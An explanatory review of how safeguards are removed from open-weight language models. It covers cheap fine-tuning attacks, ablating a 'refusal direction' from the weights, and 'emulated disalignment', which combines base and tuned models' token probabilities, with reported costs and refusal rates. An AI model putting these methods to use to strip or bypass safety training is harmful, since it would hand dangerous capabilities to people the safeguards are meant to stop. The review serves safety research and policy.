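# Removing safeguards from open-weight AI models when the base model is also public

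## Base models, tuned models and what each release makes public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are public, so anyone can download, run and change them. Developers of open-weight language models often publish two versions. The base model has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. The developer then post-trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces the tuned model (also called a chat, instruct or aligned model). Refusing is one kind of safeguard, a behaviour or limit that a developer builds into a model to prevent harmful use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, safeguards are easier to remove from an open-weight model than from one that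 stays on a company's servers, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. This is true even when the developer publishes only the tuned model. The narrower question is what an outsider can do with both versions that the tuned model alone would not allow.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by large grids of numbers called weights, does some further arithmetic and passes a new list to the next layer. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. The lists computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the text while the weights stay the same. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine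 and record the activations at every layer, but someone who chats with the model through a website can't see either.

Pretraining produces the base model's weights. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and when the network mispredicts the next token, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which means all training after that, uses less computing power and more human labour. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe its two usual steps. The developer first trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. These pairs are written in a chat template, a fixed format whose special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The developer then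 trains the model on preferences. Each instruction comes with one response that human judges or another model preferred and one they rejected, and the training widens the gap in probability between them. The model learns refusals in the same way as politeness and tidy formatting, which matters later for anyone hoping to remove one and keep the others.

Pretraining does not specifically reward a model for answering questions. A base model produces a likely continuation of its input, and a question has many likely continuations besides its answer. In an example from Nathan Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from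 Human Feedback* reports that Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI tuned from the same base model, responded to the same words with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office, then stopped.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) mentions that a base model may also respond to a question with more questions, since its training text contains lists of them. Chan and colleagues point to textbooks that print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake. A base model may do the same with a multiple-choice question, because that is a plausible way for the text to continue. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced gibberish when prompted in chat format, because models learn to use the format's markers only in post-training.

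A base model can know a great deal even if it is a poor assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional workaround, which is to write the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, perhaps after a dozen or so sample conversations, and let the model predict the assistant's next line. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think post-training mostly refines this assistant character from what the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is. The boundary between base and tuned models has also become less sharp. Many developers finish pretraining on smaller, cleaner data ("mid-training"), and Lambert notes that this has made base models more flexible.

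Developers still have decent reasons to publish base models. Other groups can do their own post-training, as the Allen Institute did, and researchers get a model that has not been trained to behave like an assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour more closely than their tuned counterparts in almost every direct comparison, which makes them better for simulating what people do.

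### What an outsider may hold, and what two versions let one compare

Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access to models, from chatbot websites, to paid interfaces that let customers train a model without access to its weights, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights released with the training data and code. For downloadable models, much depends on which weights the developer has released.

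Some developers publish only tuned weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. An outsider can then run the model privately, train it further and record its activations, but can make comparisons only between texts within that one model. This is enough to look for a refusal direction, which is a direction in the space of activations along which requests the model refuses differ from requests it answers. An outsider with only the base weights has no refusal training to remove, but has to supply the post-training to get a real assistant. The base model also lacks whatever the developer left out of the pretraining text.

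A base model and its tuned version usually have the same layers and the same arrangement of weights, so each weight in one can be compared with its counterpart in the other. Several tuned versions of one base model, such as one for chat and one for long reasoning, allow more comparisons, and checkpoints from successive stages of post-training can show what each stage changed.

The easiest way to compare a base model with its tuned version is to ask both the same questions and compare their outputs. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* did this with questions that invite a model to reflect on itself. The word "philosophy" appeared in under 9% of the base model's responses and 34% of the tuned model's, while "experience" rose from 15% to 35%. The base model could not handle the chat format, so it got plain prompts, and some of the gap may come from the format rather than the training.

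An outsider can subtract each weight of the base model from its counterpart in the tuned model without querying either model. The result, the weight difference, is a complete record of what post-training changed, but it is a long list of unlabeled numbers.

Outsiders can also compare the two models' activations, the internal numbers each model computes as it processes text. When both models process the same text, differences in their activations show where tuning has an effect on that text. The comparison makes sense only if the same pattern of activations means roughly the same thing in both models. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which tools for picking out meaningful patterns, built on a base model, carried over well to the tuned one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines a harmless example, the habit in Llama 3.1 8B of agreeing with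 whatever opinion the user has stated. The components that carry the stated opinion already existed in the base model, and tuning made them stronger. The ten strongest had an average effect on the output of 0.116 on a normalised scale, against 0.051 for the same ten before tuning. The components that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. Outsiders can also replace some activations in one model's run with those from the other to see what they cause, a technique called activation patching.

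### A model with four weights

A toy example shows what an outsider can and cannot learn by subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's. Suppose a model consists of one 2-by-2 matrix of weights, which is $B$ in the base model. Tuning adds a change $H$ that makes the model helpful and a change $G$ that makes it end every answer with a greeting. The greeting stands in for a safeguard because the developer wanted it and an outsider may not.

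$$B=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The developer publishes $B$ and the tuned model $T$:

$$T=B+H+G=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\5&4\end{pmatrix}$$

With $T$ alone, an outsider has no way of telling how much of any number came from tuning. With both, the answer takes one subtraction and is exact:

$$T-B=H+G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

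The outsider wants $B+H$, the helpful model without the greeting, but can't work it out from the sum alone. The 3 in the lower left corner is 2 for helpfulness plus 1 for the greeting, but 0 plus 3 or 5 minus 2 would fit equally well. The four known sums are not enough to determine the eight unknown numbers. Subtracting the whole difference from $T$ removes the helpfulness along with the greeting and leaves $B$, which the outsider had already downloaded. Subtracting half of it weakens both habits.

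To get further, the outsider needs information about what the model does. Suppose the matrix takes a list of two activations as input, and the list $(0,1)$ occurs only at the end of an answer. The base model turns it into $(1,3)$ and the tuned model into $(2,4)$. The difference of $(1,1)$ comes entirely from $G$, because $H$ does nothing to that input. Comparing the two outputs therefore gives the right-hand column of the greeting change, but the left-hand column is still a mixture of $G$ and $H$. If the developer had also published a clean twin, a copy from just before the greeting training, its matrix would be $B+H$ and the outsider could simply use that copy.

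Real models have billions of weights and many layers that feed into one another, and a single weight can affect several behaviors, so there may be no clear $H$ and $G$. Often the developer could not identify them either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) faced a similar problem when it compared base and tuned models on how far a person's own preference may override a cultural norm. Tuning made Llama and Qwen models more likely to side with the personal preference, but the shift differed between model families. The developers' public documentation described the aims of post-training but did not include the full data or the reward criteria, so the paper could offer only a plausible reason for the differences.

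### What the tuned weights alone already allow

Any advantage from having the base model should be compared with training the tuned model a little further, which doesn't require the base model and was cheap by 2023. In October of that year Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that ten training examples, at a cost of under $0.20, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. They used a paid training service and never had the weights. Ordinary harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. The same month Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported similar results for Meta's largest tuned model of the time, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Instead of retraining the whole model, they trained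 an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. (For a matrix of a million numbers, an adapter may need only a few thousand.) On their main set of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 and the altered one refused 5, while the score on a broad test of knowledge went from 0.62 to 0.63. They did not release the altered weights, the data or the exact method. Refusal counts don't measure the quality of a model's answers, but the nearly unchanged knowledge score makes it unlikely that the training wrecked the model.

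Later work has mostly strengthened those results. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that the cost of removing safeguards from a model of the same size had dropped to a few dollars. In OpenAI's own tests before releasing gpt-oss, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further until it refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, with its general abilities intact. They criticised the usual practice of testing how often the released version refuses, since a determined attacker will modify it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain (2026), still cites the 2023 studies for the same point, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats harm after malicious further training as part of any worst-case assessment.

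Removing safeguards is more serious in larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without their safeguards in two families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. The gap in dangerous capability between the two versions widened as the models grew. Their measure is rough (the score on a multiple-choice test of relevant knowledge, multiplied by the rate of compliance), but a widening gap is what one would expect if refusals hide knowledge without removing it.

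There is less evidence for the largest open models. CTC West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the counterterrorism centre at the US Military Academy, cites a demonstration on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights. It adds that removing safeguards from frontier models is uncertain and in many cases makes the model perform worse. An attacker would therefore benefit from a method that did less damage, whether or not it used a base model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, argue that training and running models of this size takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. CTC West Point, however, considers the hardware a logistical barrier that would no longer limit access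 once one party with enough of it removed such a model's safeguards and offered the model online to anyone with an account.

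## Refusal as one direction, found in tuned and base models alike

Training a tuned model a little further removes its refusals but doesn't show how the model refuses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in tuned models depend heavily on one direction in the activations, and that a model largely stops refusing when it can't represent that direction. They found the direction by comparing two kinds of request within the same tuned model, so the method doesn't require access to the base model.

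### A picture with two activations

A harmless habit shows the idea. Suppose a tuned model ends its answer with a greeting when the user writes a letter, but not when the user types a bare command. Suppose also that the model's activations are a list of just two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on graph paper. Someone curious about the habit runs the model on many letters and many commands, then averages the activations for each group. The letters average $(5,6)$ and the commands $(2,2)$. The arrow from the second point to the first is

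$$\mathbf{r}=(5,6)-(2,2)=(3,4)$$

This arrow is 5 units long, so an arrow of length 1 pointing the same way is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Letters differ in topic and length, as do commands, but most of that variation cancels in the averages. So the arrow mainly reflects whatever letters have in common and commands lack, which might be the greeting or something else about letters.

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the arrow and keeps the rest. A letter with activations $(4,7)$ has $4\times0.6+7\times0.8=8$ units along it, so it becomes

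$$(4,7)-8\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(-0.8,\,0.6)$$

A command at $(2,1)$ has 2 units along the arrow and becomes $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. Both points now have zero along the arrow, so the rest of the model can't use that direction to tell letters from commands. Adding the arrow instead moves the command at $(2,1)$ to $(5,5)$, close to the average letter, and the model will probably greet the user. With only two numbers, ablation removes half of what the model represents. In a real model each list has thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else in place.

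### Thirteen tuned models

Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests instead of letters and commands, and refusal instead of the greeting. They studied 13 tuned models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They then gave each model 100 new harmful requests and measured how many responses contained a stock refusal phrase and how many a second AI model judged safe. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the share of responses with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe from 97% to 15%. The other models also largely stopped refusing.

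Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B would not list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Ablation alone could have stopped refusals by breaking something that refusal needs. Since adding the same direction also produces refusals, the two results together are much better evidence that the direction controls them.

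The researchers also showed that editing the weights once has exactly the same effect as ablating the direction every time the model runs. The edited model is an ordinary set of weights that anyone can copy and share. People online commonly call the technique "abliteration".

The edit did little damage to most abilities. The average drop on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning was under 1%, though Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on school mathematics problems. However, every edited model scored 1 to 6 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons for the secrecy. Correcting a user may therefore rely on some of the same internal mechanisms as refusing a request.

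The edit's effect on Llama 2 depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. On a second set of harmful requests, the edited 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9% without a system prompt and 22.6% with its default one, which asks for safe answers. For the 70B model, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Edited Qwen models behaved much the same with or without a system prompt, even when it was Llama 2's. So Llama 2 has some way of declining that the edit doesn't disable, at least when instructions tell it to be safe. This offers little protection, because anyone who runs the weights can leave the instructions out.

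### What the base model already contains

Arditi and colleagues studied base models only in an appendix, where they tested whether safety training creates the refusal direction or the base model already has it. They ran four base models and their tuned versions on the same requests and measured how closely the activations aligned with the tuned model's refusal direction. In both base and tuned models, the activations aligned closely for harmful requests and poorly for harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the direction comes from pretraining and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

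They also wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests, which was too strong. Follow-up experiments later in 2024 gave three base models 100 harmful requests, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of them on average, against 90% for their tuned versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the tuned model's refusal direction to the base model produced more refusals, and ablating it nearly eliminated them. Tuning seems to have strengthened a tendency to refuse that these two models already had.

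LLaMA 1 7B fit the pattern less well. The base model refused about half of the requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas its tuned version gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still produced refusals, and with the base model's own direction, the model often claimed that it did not understand the request or could not fulfill it. Ablation did not stop the base model from refusing.

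Newer base models may have picked up refusals from ChatGPT transcripts in their training text. That can't explain refusals by LLaMA 1, whose training text predates ChatGPT, but people wrote "sorry, I can't help with that" online before there were chatbots. Pythia 12B, which was pretrained on a known public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests in a similar check. Developers also shape the pretraining data. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, and Qwen 2's data included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models, so some recent base models may in effect have had a little post-training.

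An outsider who wants to use the base model against the tuned one needs a refusal direction found in the base model to work in the tuned model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut that to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. They also tried removing a direction found in a version of the same base model that had been through only the first stage of post-training, which cut refusals to 36%. Adding the base model's direction made the tuned model refuse 8% of harmless requests, while adding the tuned model's own direction made it refuse all of them.

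The failure is specific to refusal. When Du and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a direction that separates true statements from false ones, the base model's direction worked about as well in the tuned model as the tuned model's own. They report that refusal directions also transferred poorly from base to tuned in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two models where the tuned direction had worked well in the base model.

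This result and Arditi and colleagues' appendix can both be true, because the two groups measured different things. Arditi and colleagues checked whether the base model's activations differ along the tuned model's direction. Du and colleagues computed a new direction from the base model and found that it pointed a very different way from the tuned model's. In the two-number picture, suppose letters and commands differ by $(5,0)$ in the base model and by $(3,4)$ in the tuned one. Along the tuned model's direction, the base model's two groups are still 3 units apart. But an outsider who removes the base model's direction from the tuned model removes only the first number. That leaves a gap of $(0,4)$, or 4 of the original 5 units, which is probably enough for the greeting to survive.

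Later evidence suggests the base model is even less useful for this purpose. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse by three different methods, keeping the data as similar as the methods allowed. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. If one base model can lead to several refusal directions, the base model alone isn't enough to identify which one a developer's training produced. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer publishes checkpoints from each training stage. Labunets found that the base model barely refuses and has a negligible refusal direction, and that a working one appears at the first stage of fine-tuning.

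Refusal therefore seems to come partly from pretraining, and how much varies from model to model. This is scientifically interesting but has little practical value for someone who already has the tuned model, because the direction found in that model works best.

### Whether one direction is enough

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper can be read to mean either that removing a single direction is enough to stop most refusals or that refusal consists only of that direction. They presented their work as proof that such a direction exists and did not claim to have found the best one. Later research has mostly challenged the second reading.

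Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions remove refusals when ablated and cause them when added. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with no negative weights. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension, but at every model size some directions in the larger cones worked badly.

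A model can have many effective refusal directions without having many refusal mechanisms. Two directions at right angles can still influence each other because later layers mix them, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed. They therefore set a stricter test, under which removing one direction must not change how strongly the other shows up at any layer. Several directions passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than removing the single direction computed from averages. This is good evidence for separate mechanisms, but the researchers note that they optimised every direction towards the same target responses, so some may be less distinct than they appear.

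In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones that represent distinct features.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something a language model can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs in Gemma 2 9B had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

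When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals broadly. An outsider who wants to remove only the safety refusals may be glad to keep the rest, since a model that says a question makes no sense is more useful than one that invents an answer.

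Removing a single direction was not enough in at least one clear case. Du and colleagues took the version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through only the first stage of post-training and removed its own refusal direction, but refusals fell only from 99% to 79%. In the fully tuned version, refusals fell from nearly the same starting rate to 1%, so the difference could not be predicted from the models' behaviour alone.

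Labunets offers an explanation for why refusal is so concentrated in the first place. Safety training tends to repeat the same openings, such as "I'm sorry", and when every example pushes the model towards the same first word, it pushes the activations in much the same direction. The mathematics for the training targets is simple. If $f$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first word, the effective number of directions in those targets (their "stable rank") is

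$$\frac{1}{f}$$

The measure of variety in refusals' first words equals 1 when all refusals start with the same word and 4 when four first words are equally common. In OLMo 2 1B, refusals with more varied openings were harder to remove through one direction, which suggests that varying the openings could be an easy defence. The evidence comes from one small model, but it fits well with the finding that different training methods produce different refusal directions. It also suggests that the single direction results partly from how developers happen to write refusals.

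All of these directions come from the tuned model. If refusal has several components, an attacker may need more effort or may fail to remove some refusals, but this doesn't increase the need for the base model.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

A direction computed from the average activations on harmful and harmless requests could represent any consistent difference between the two sets. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that theirs might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that tuned models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. As a model finishes reading a request, its activations group by whether the request is harmful. Just before the answer begins, they group by whether the model is about to refuse. If the model is going to accept a harmful request, its activations group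 with those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, then with those for accepted requests just before the answer.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse it, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish them. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

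The first result is fairly convincing, but the second has another possible explanation. "No" is also a word of refusal, and a reader of the researchers' summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked whether the refusal direction was simply making the model say it. The researchers replied that the direction does seem to work in a shallow way, by bringing out refusal words that suit the context. This makes it hard to tell whether the model answered "No" because its judgement was unchanged or because the direction pushed it towards that word. The case for two directions is stronger given the researchers' separate finding that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of which requests were harmful.

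The distinction may also help explain the base-model results. Pretraining on human writing should teach a model to represent whether a text is about something dangerous, but is much less likely to teach it to respond with a polite refusal. Arditi and colleagues could tell harmful and harmless requests apart in base models, perhaps mainly because of this representation of harm. This is a guess, since the 2025 experiments used only tuned models. If it is right, removing refusal leaves the model's recognition of harm intact, and defenders can use that recognition to build safeguards. *HARC* (2026) tries to do this by tying the two directions together.

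### How much risk the method added

Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights and warned that their findings might not hold for larger ones. In September 2026, Shi, Chen and Shen reported in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* that they had used directional ablation on GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion weights. It cut refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven sets of harmful requests, and they detected no loss of ability. However, the model still refused some requests concerning violence, sexual content and hate under every version of the method they tried.

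In their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues accepted that their method "marginally lowers the bar for jailbreaking open-source model weights", but argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing such models, because further training could already remove refusals. People sometimes overstate this as a claim that the method added no new risk. The paper's own comparison suggests that anyone determined to misuse an open-weight model in early 2024 already had a method at least as good. In Llama 3 8B, further training brought refusals to 0% and ablation brought them to 1%, while 8% of responses were judged safe after further training, against 15% after ablation.

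The new method, ablation, was easier than further training, however. Further training takes a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, and the researchers said that making a good one takes real effort. Ablation needs the requests but no answers or training, and they estimated its computing cost for a 70-billion-weight model at under $5. A year earlier, the attack by Lermen and colleagues on a model of that size had cost up to $200. Neither sum would stop a serious attacker, but not needing harmful answers or training probably matters to hobbyists.

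Hobbyists did take up the weight edit, which Shi and colleagues call "the most widely circulated way to uncensor open weights", and edited versions of many models are now available to people who could not have made them. It is hard to know how much of this the paper caused. Many of the same people might have downloaded models altered by further training instead, and popularity is not evidence of harm. Arditi and colleagues also argued reasonably for publishing on the grounds that policymakers should know how fragile refusals are. Their judgement of "marginally" holds up well for capable attackers, who gained little, but it now looks too low for everyone else, because the method let a few enthusiasts easily supply edited models to everyone who wanted one.

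## Comparing the outputs of a base model and its tuned version

Unlike directional ablation, emulated disalignment needs both the base model and its tuned version, and it doesn't change the weights of either. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token, to favour tokens that tuning had made less likely. The combination usually produced harmful replies more often than either model did alone. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2024.

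### The reward implied by two sets of probabilities

The method rests on an identity from reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training. The developer scores replies with a number, the reward, and trains the model to earn more of it, with a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$, the model that best balances reward against penalty is

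$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, in units set by the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given request, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities gives the reward up to a constant. An outsider can compute this logarithm without seeing the developer's scores.

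Take the harmless habit of ending a letter with a greeting. Suppose that at the end of a letter the two models give these probabilities to what comes next:

| What comes next | Base model | Tuned model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting | 0.2 | 0.6 | $\log 3\approx 1.10$ |
| The word "Done" | 0.4 | 0.1 | $\log 0.25\approx -1.39$ |
| Anything else | 0.4 | 0.3 | $\log 0.75\approx -0.29$ |

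Adding 5 to all three rewards would change nothing, because the rescaling cancels it. The outsider therefore learns only the differences between the rewards. For example, the greeting's reward is about 2.5 higher than the reward for "Done".

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this mapping between language models and rewards, and used it to train models on human preferences without reinforcement learning. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) then used it without further training, by computing the log-ratio from a small base model and its tuned version and applying it to the probabilities of a much larger base model. In one example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place but not reliably the right one, while the large base model has the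 facts but may continue with a year instead. Combining them gives the right city. Across three model families, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large one.

The log-ratio records how tuning changed the model's behaviour, but it does not necessarily reveal the reward the developer actually used. Mitchell and colleagues point out that any tuned model can be treated as if it had maximised the reward implied by the log-ratio, even if the model never went through reinforcement learning. Whether the log-ratio also measures safety needs to be tested.

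Zhou and colleagues tested the log-ratio on harmful requests whose replies people had already sorted into better and worse. In all four of their model families, it tended to be higher for the safe replies. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same pattern in newer Qwen models, where the tuned version gave a harmful reply much less probability than the base model did. But the measure is crude because it depends heavily on the exact tokens. Training that raises the log-ratio for one reply may leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for another reply with the same meaning. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained log-ratio rewards and purpose-built reward models on the same data, then compared how well each picked the better of two replies. The log-ratio did worse when the replies were paraphrases or translations, but about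 as well or better on mathematics and code.

The difference also varies over the course of a reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the base and tuned models' probabilities on harmful requests is about 1.8 near the start and falls to about 0.5 later. This fits with the fact that refusals open with stock phrases. After the first few words, the two models' predictions are mostly similar.

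Zhou and colleagues added the observation that the safety reward can be reversed. Training a base model to earn as little of this reward as possible would make it harmful, and they showed mathematically that combining the output probabilities of the base and tuned models gives the same result without any training. The equivalence is exact for whole replies but approximate when the models generate one token at a time, as they must in practice.

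### Four pairs of models

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama 1 with Vicuna, Llama 2 with its chat version, Mistral with its instruct version, and Alpaca with Beaver. Alpaca's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, but without safety training, so it is closer to a version of Beaver without safeguards than to an ordinary base model.

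The requests came from three public collections, with 200 harmless and 200 harmful ones from each. The replies were marked automatically by OpenAI's moderation tool, which processes only the reply, and Llama Guard, which also processes the request. Counting harmless and harmful requests separately, that makes twelve comparisons per model family and 48 in all. The competing methods also involved no training. Two of them prompted the base model and the tuned model, respectively, to behave badly, and the third used only the base model, contrasting it under two different prompts. Emulated disalignment had the highest harmful rate in 43 of the 48 comparisons. The table gives the averages, in per cent.

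| Family | Prompted tuned model | Prompted base model | Contrast within the base model | Contrast of base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

The paper's abstract describes the result as a doubling of the base models' harmfulness. That is right for Alpaca, but for the other three, harmfulness rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8.

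For Llama 2, the method's 37.0% should be compared with the 21.3% that the base model reached with only a prompt, rather than with 2.1%, because anyone who can use the method already has the base model. Contrasting the base model with itself raised the figure to 28.0%, so the tuned version accounts for the last 9 points. In the other families it accounts for between 5.6 and 10.1. Zhou and colleagues also found that a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt matched the standard form of their method, although examples improved the method as well. They describe the attack as a way of making an already harmful base model worse, which is different from breaking the tuned model's safeguards.

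The harmful rates are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the replies. On the harmless requests in one collection, the share of Llama 2 replies that Llama Guard marked as harmful rose from 5.3% to 23.5%. For Alpaca it reached 62.2%. Someone who wants competent help with something dangerous would probably find a model that answers innocent questions with abuse a nuisance. The judges counted both offensive and dangerous replies as harmful, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct or whether the combined model could still do ordinary tasks. Lermen and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues did test the general ability of their altered models and found it mostly preserved.

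There is good reason to expect worse results here, because the log-ratio mixes helpfulness with refusal, as the weight difference did in the four-weight example, and reversing it works against both. Zhou and colleagues accept that reversing the reward should mainly make a model less helpful on harmless requests. They also found that a stronger reversal raised the rate of harmful responses only up to a point. Beyond it, the text became repetitive or meaningless and the rate fell. Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights showed the same rise and fall.

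The experiments do not show how emulated disalignment compares with further training or directional ablation, because they did not test it against a modified tuned model on these four families. Emulated disalignment takes more compute to run than an ablated model, because it needs two models for every token.

The two models must also share a vocabulary, because the method compares probabilities token by token, but the tuned model doesn't have to be built from that base model. Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca use the same vocabulary, and pairing the Llama 1 base model with the tuned Llama 2 gave a harmful rate of 33.5%, slightly above the 32.0% for Llama 1 with its own tuned version. Withholding a base model therefore might not prevent the attack if another base model with the same vocabulary is public.

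### Whether safer tuning backfires

According to the paper, whose subtitle includes the warning that safety alignment "may backfire", the more a developer does to make a model safe, the more harm someone can do by reversing that work. This is a stronger claim than saying safeguards are easy to remove, because reversing them would make the model more harmful than the base model, while removing them only returns it to roughly the base model's level.

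Zhou and colleagues tested the claim in a controlled experiment. They trained seven safer versions of one base model on the same preference data, varying the strength of the safety training by a factor of 64. They then reversed each version and scored the replies with a reward model trained on the same preferences. Over most of the range, safer tuned models produced reversed models that scored as less safe. The researchers were surprised that the reversed models even scored as less safe than models they had directly trained to be harmful. With the strongest safety training, however, the reversed models gave short replies with little harm in them, and direct training produced much more harmful replies. A gentler reversal was more effective in that case.

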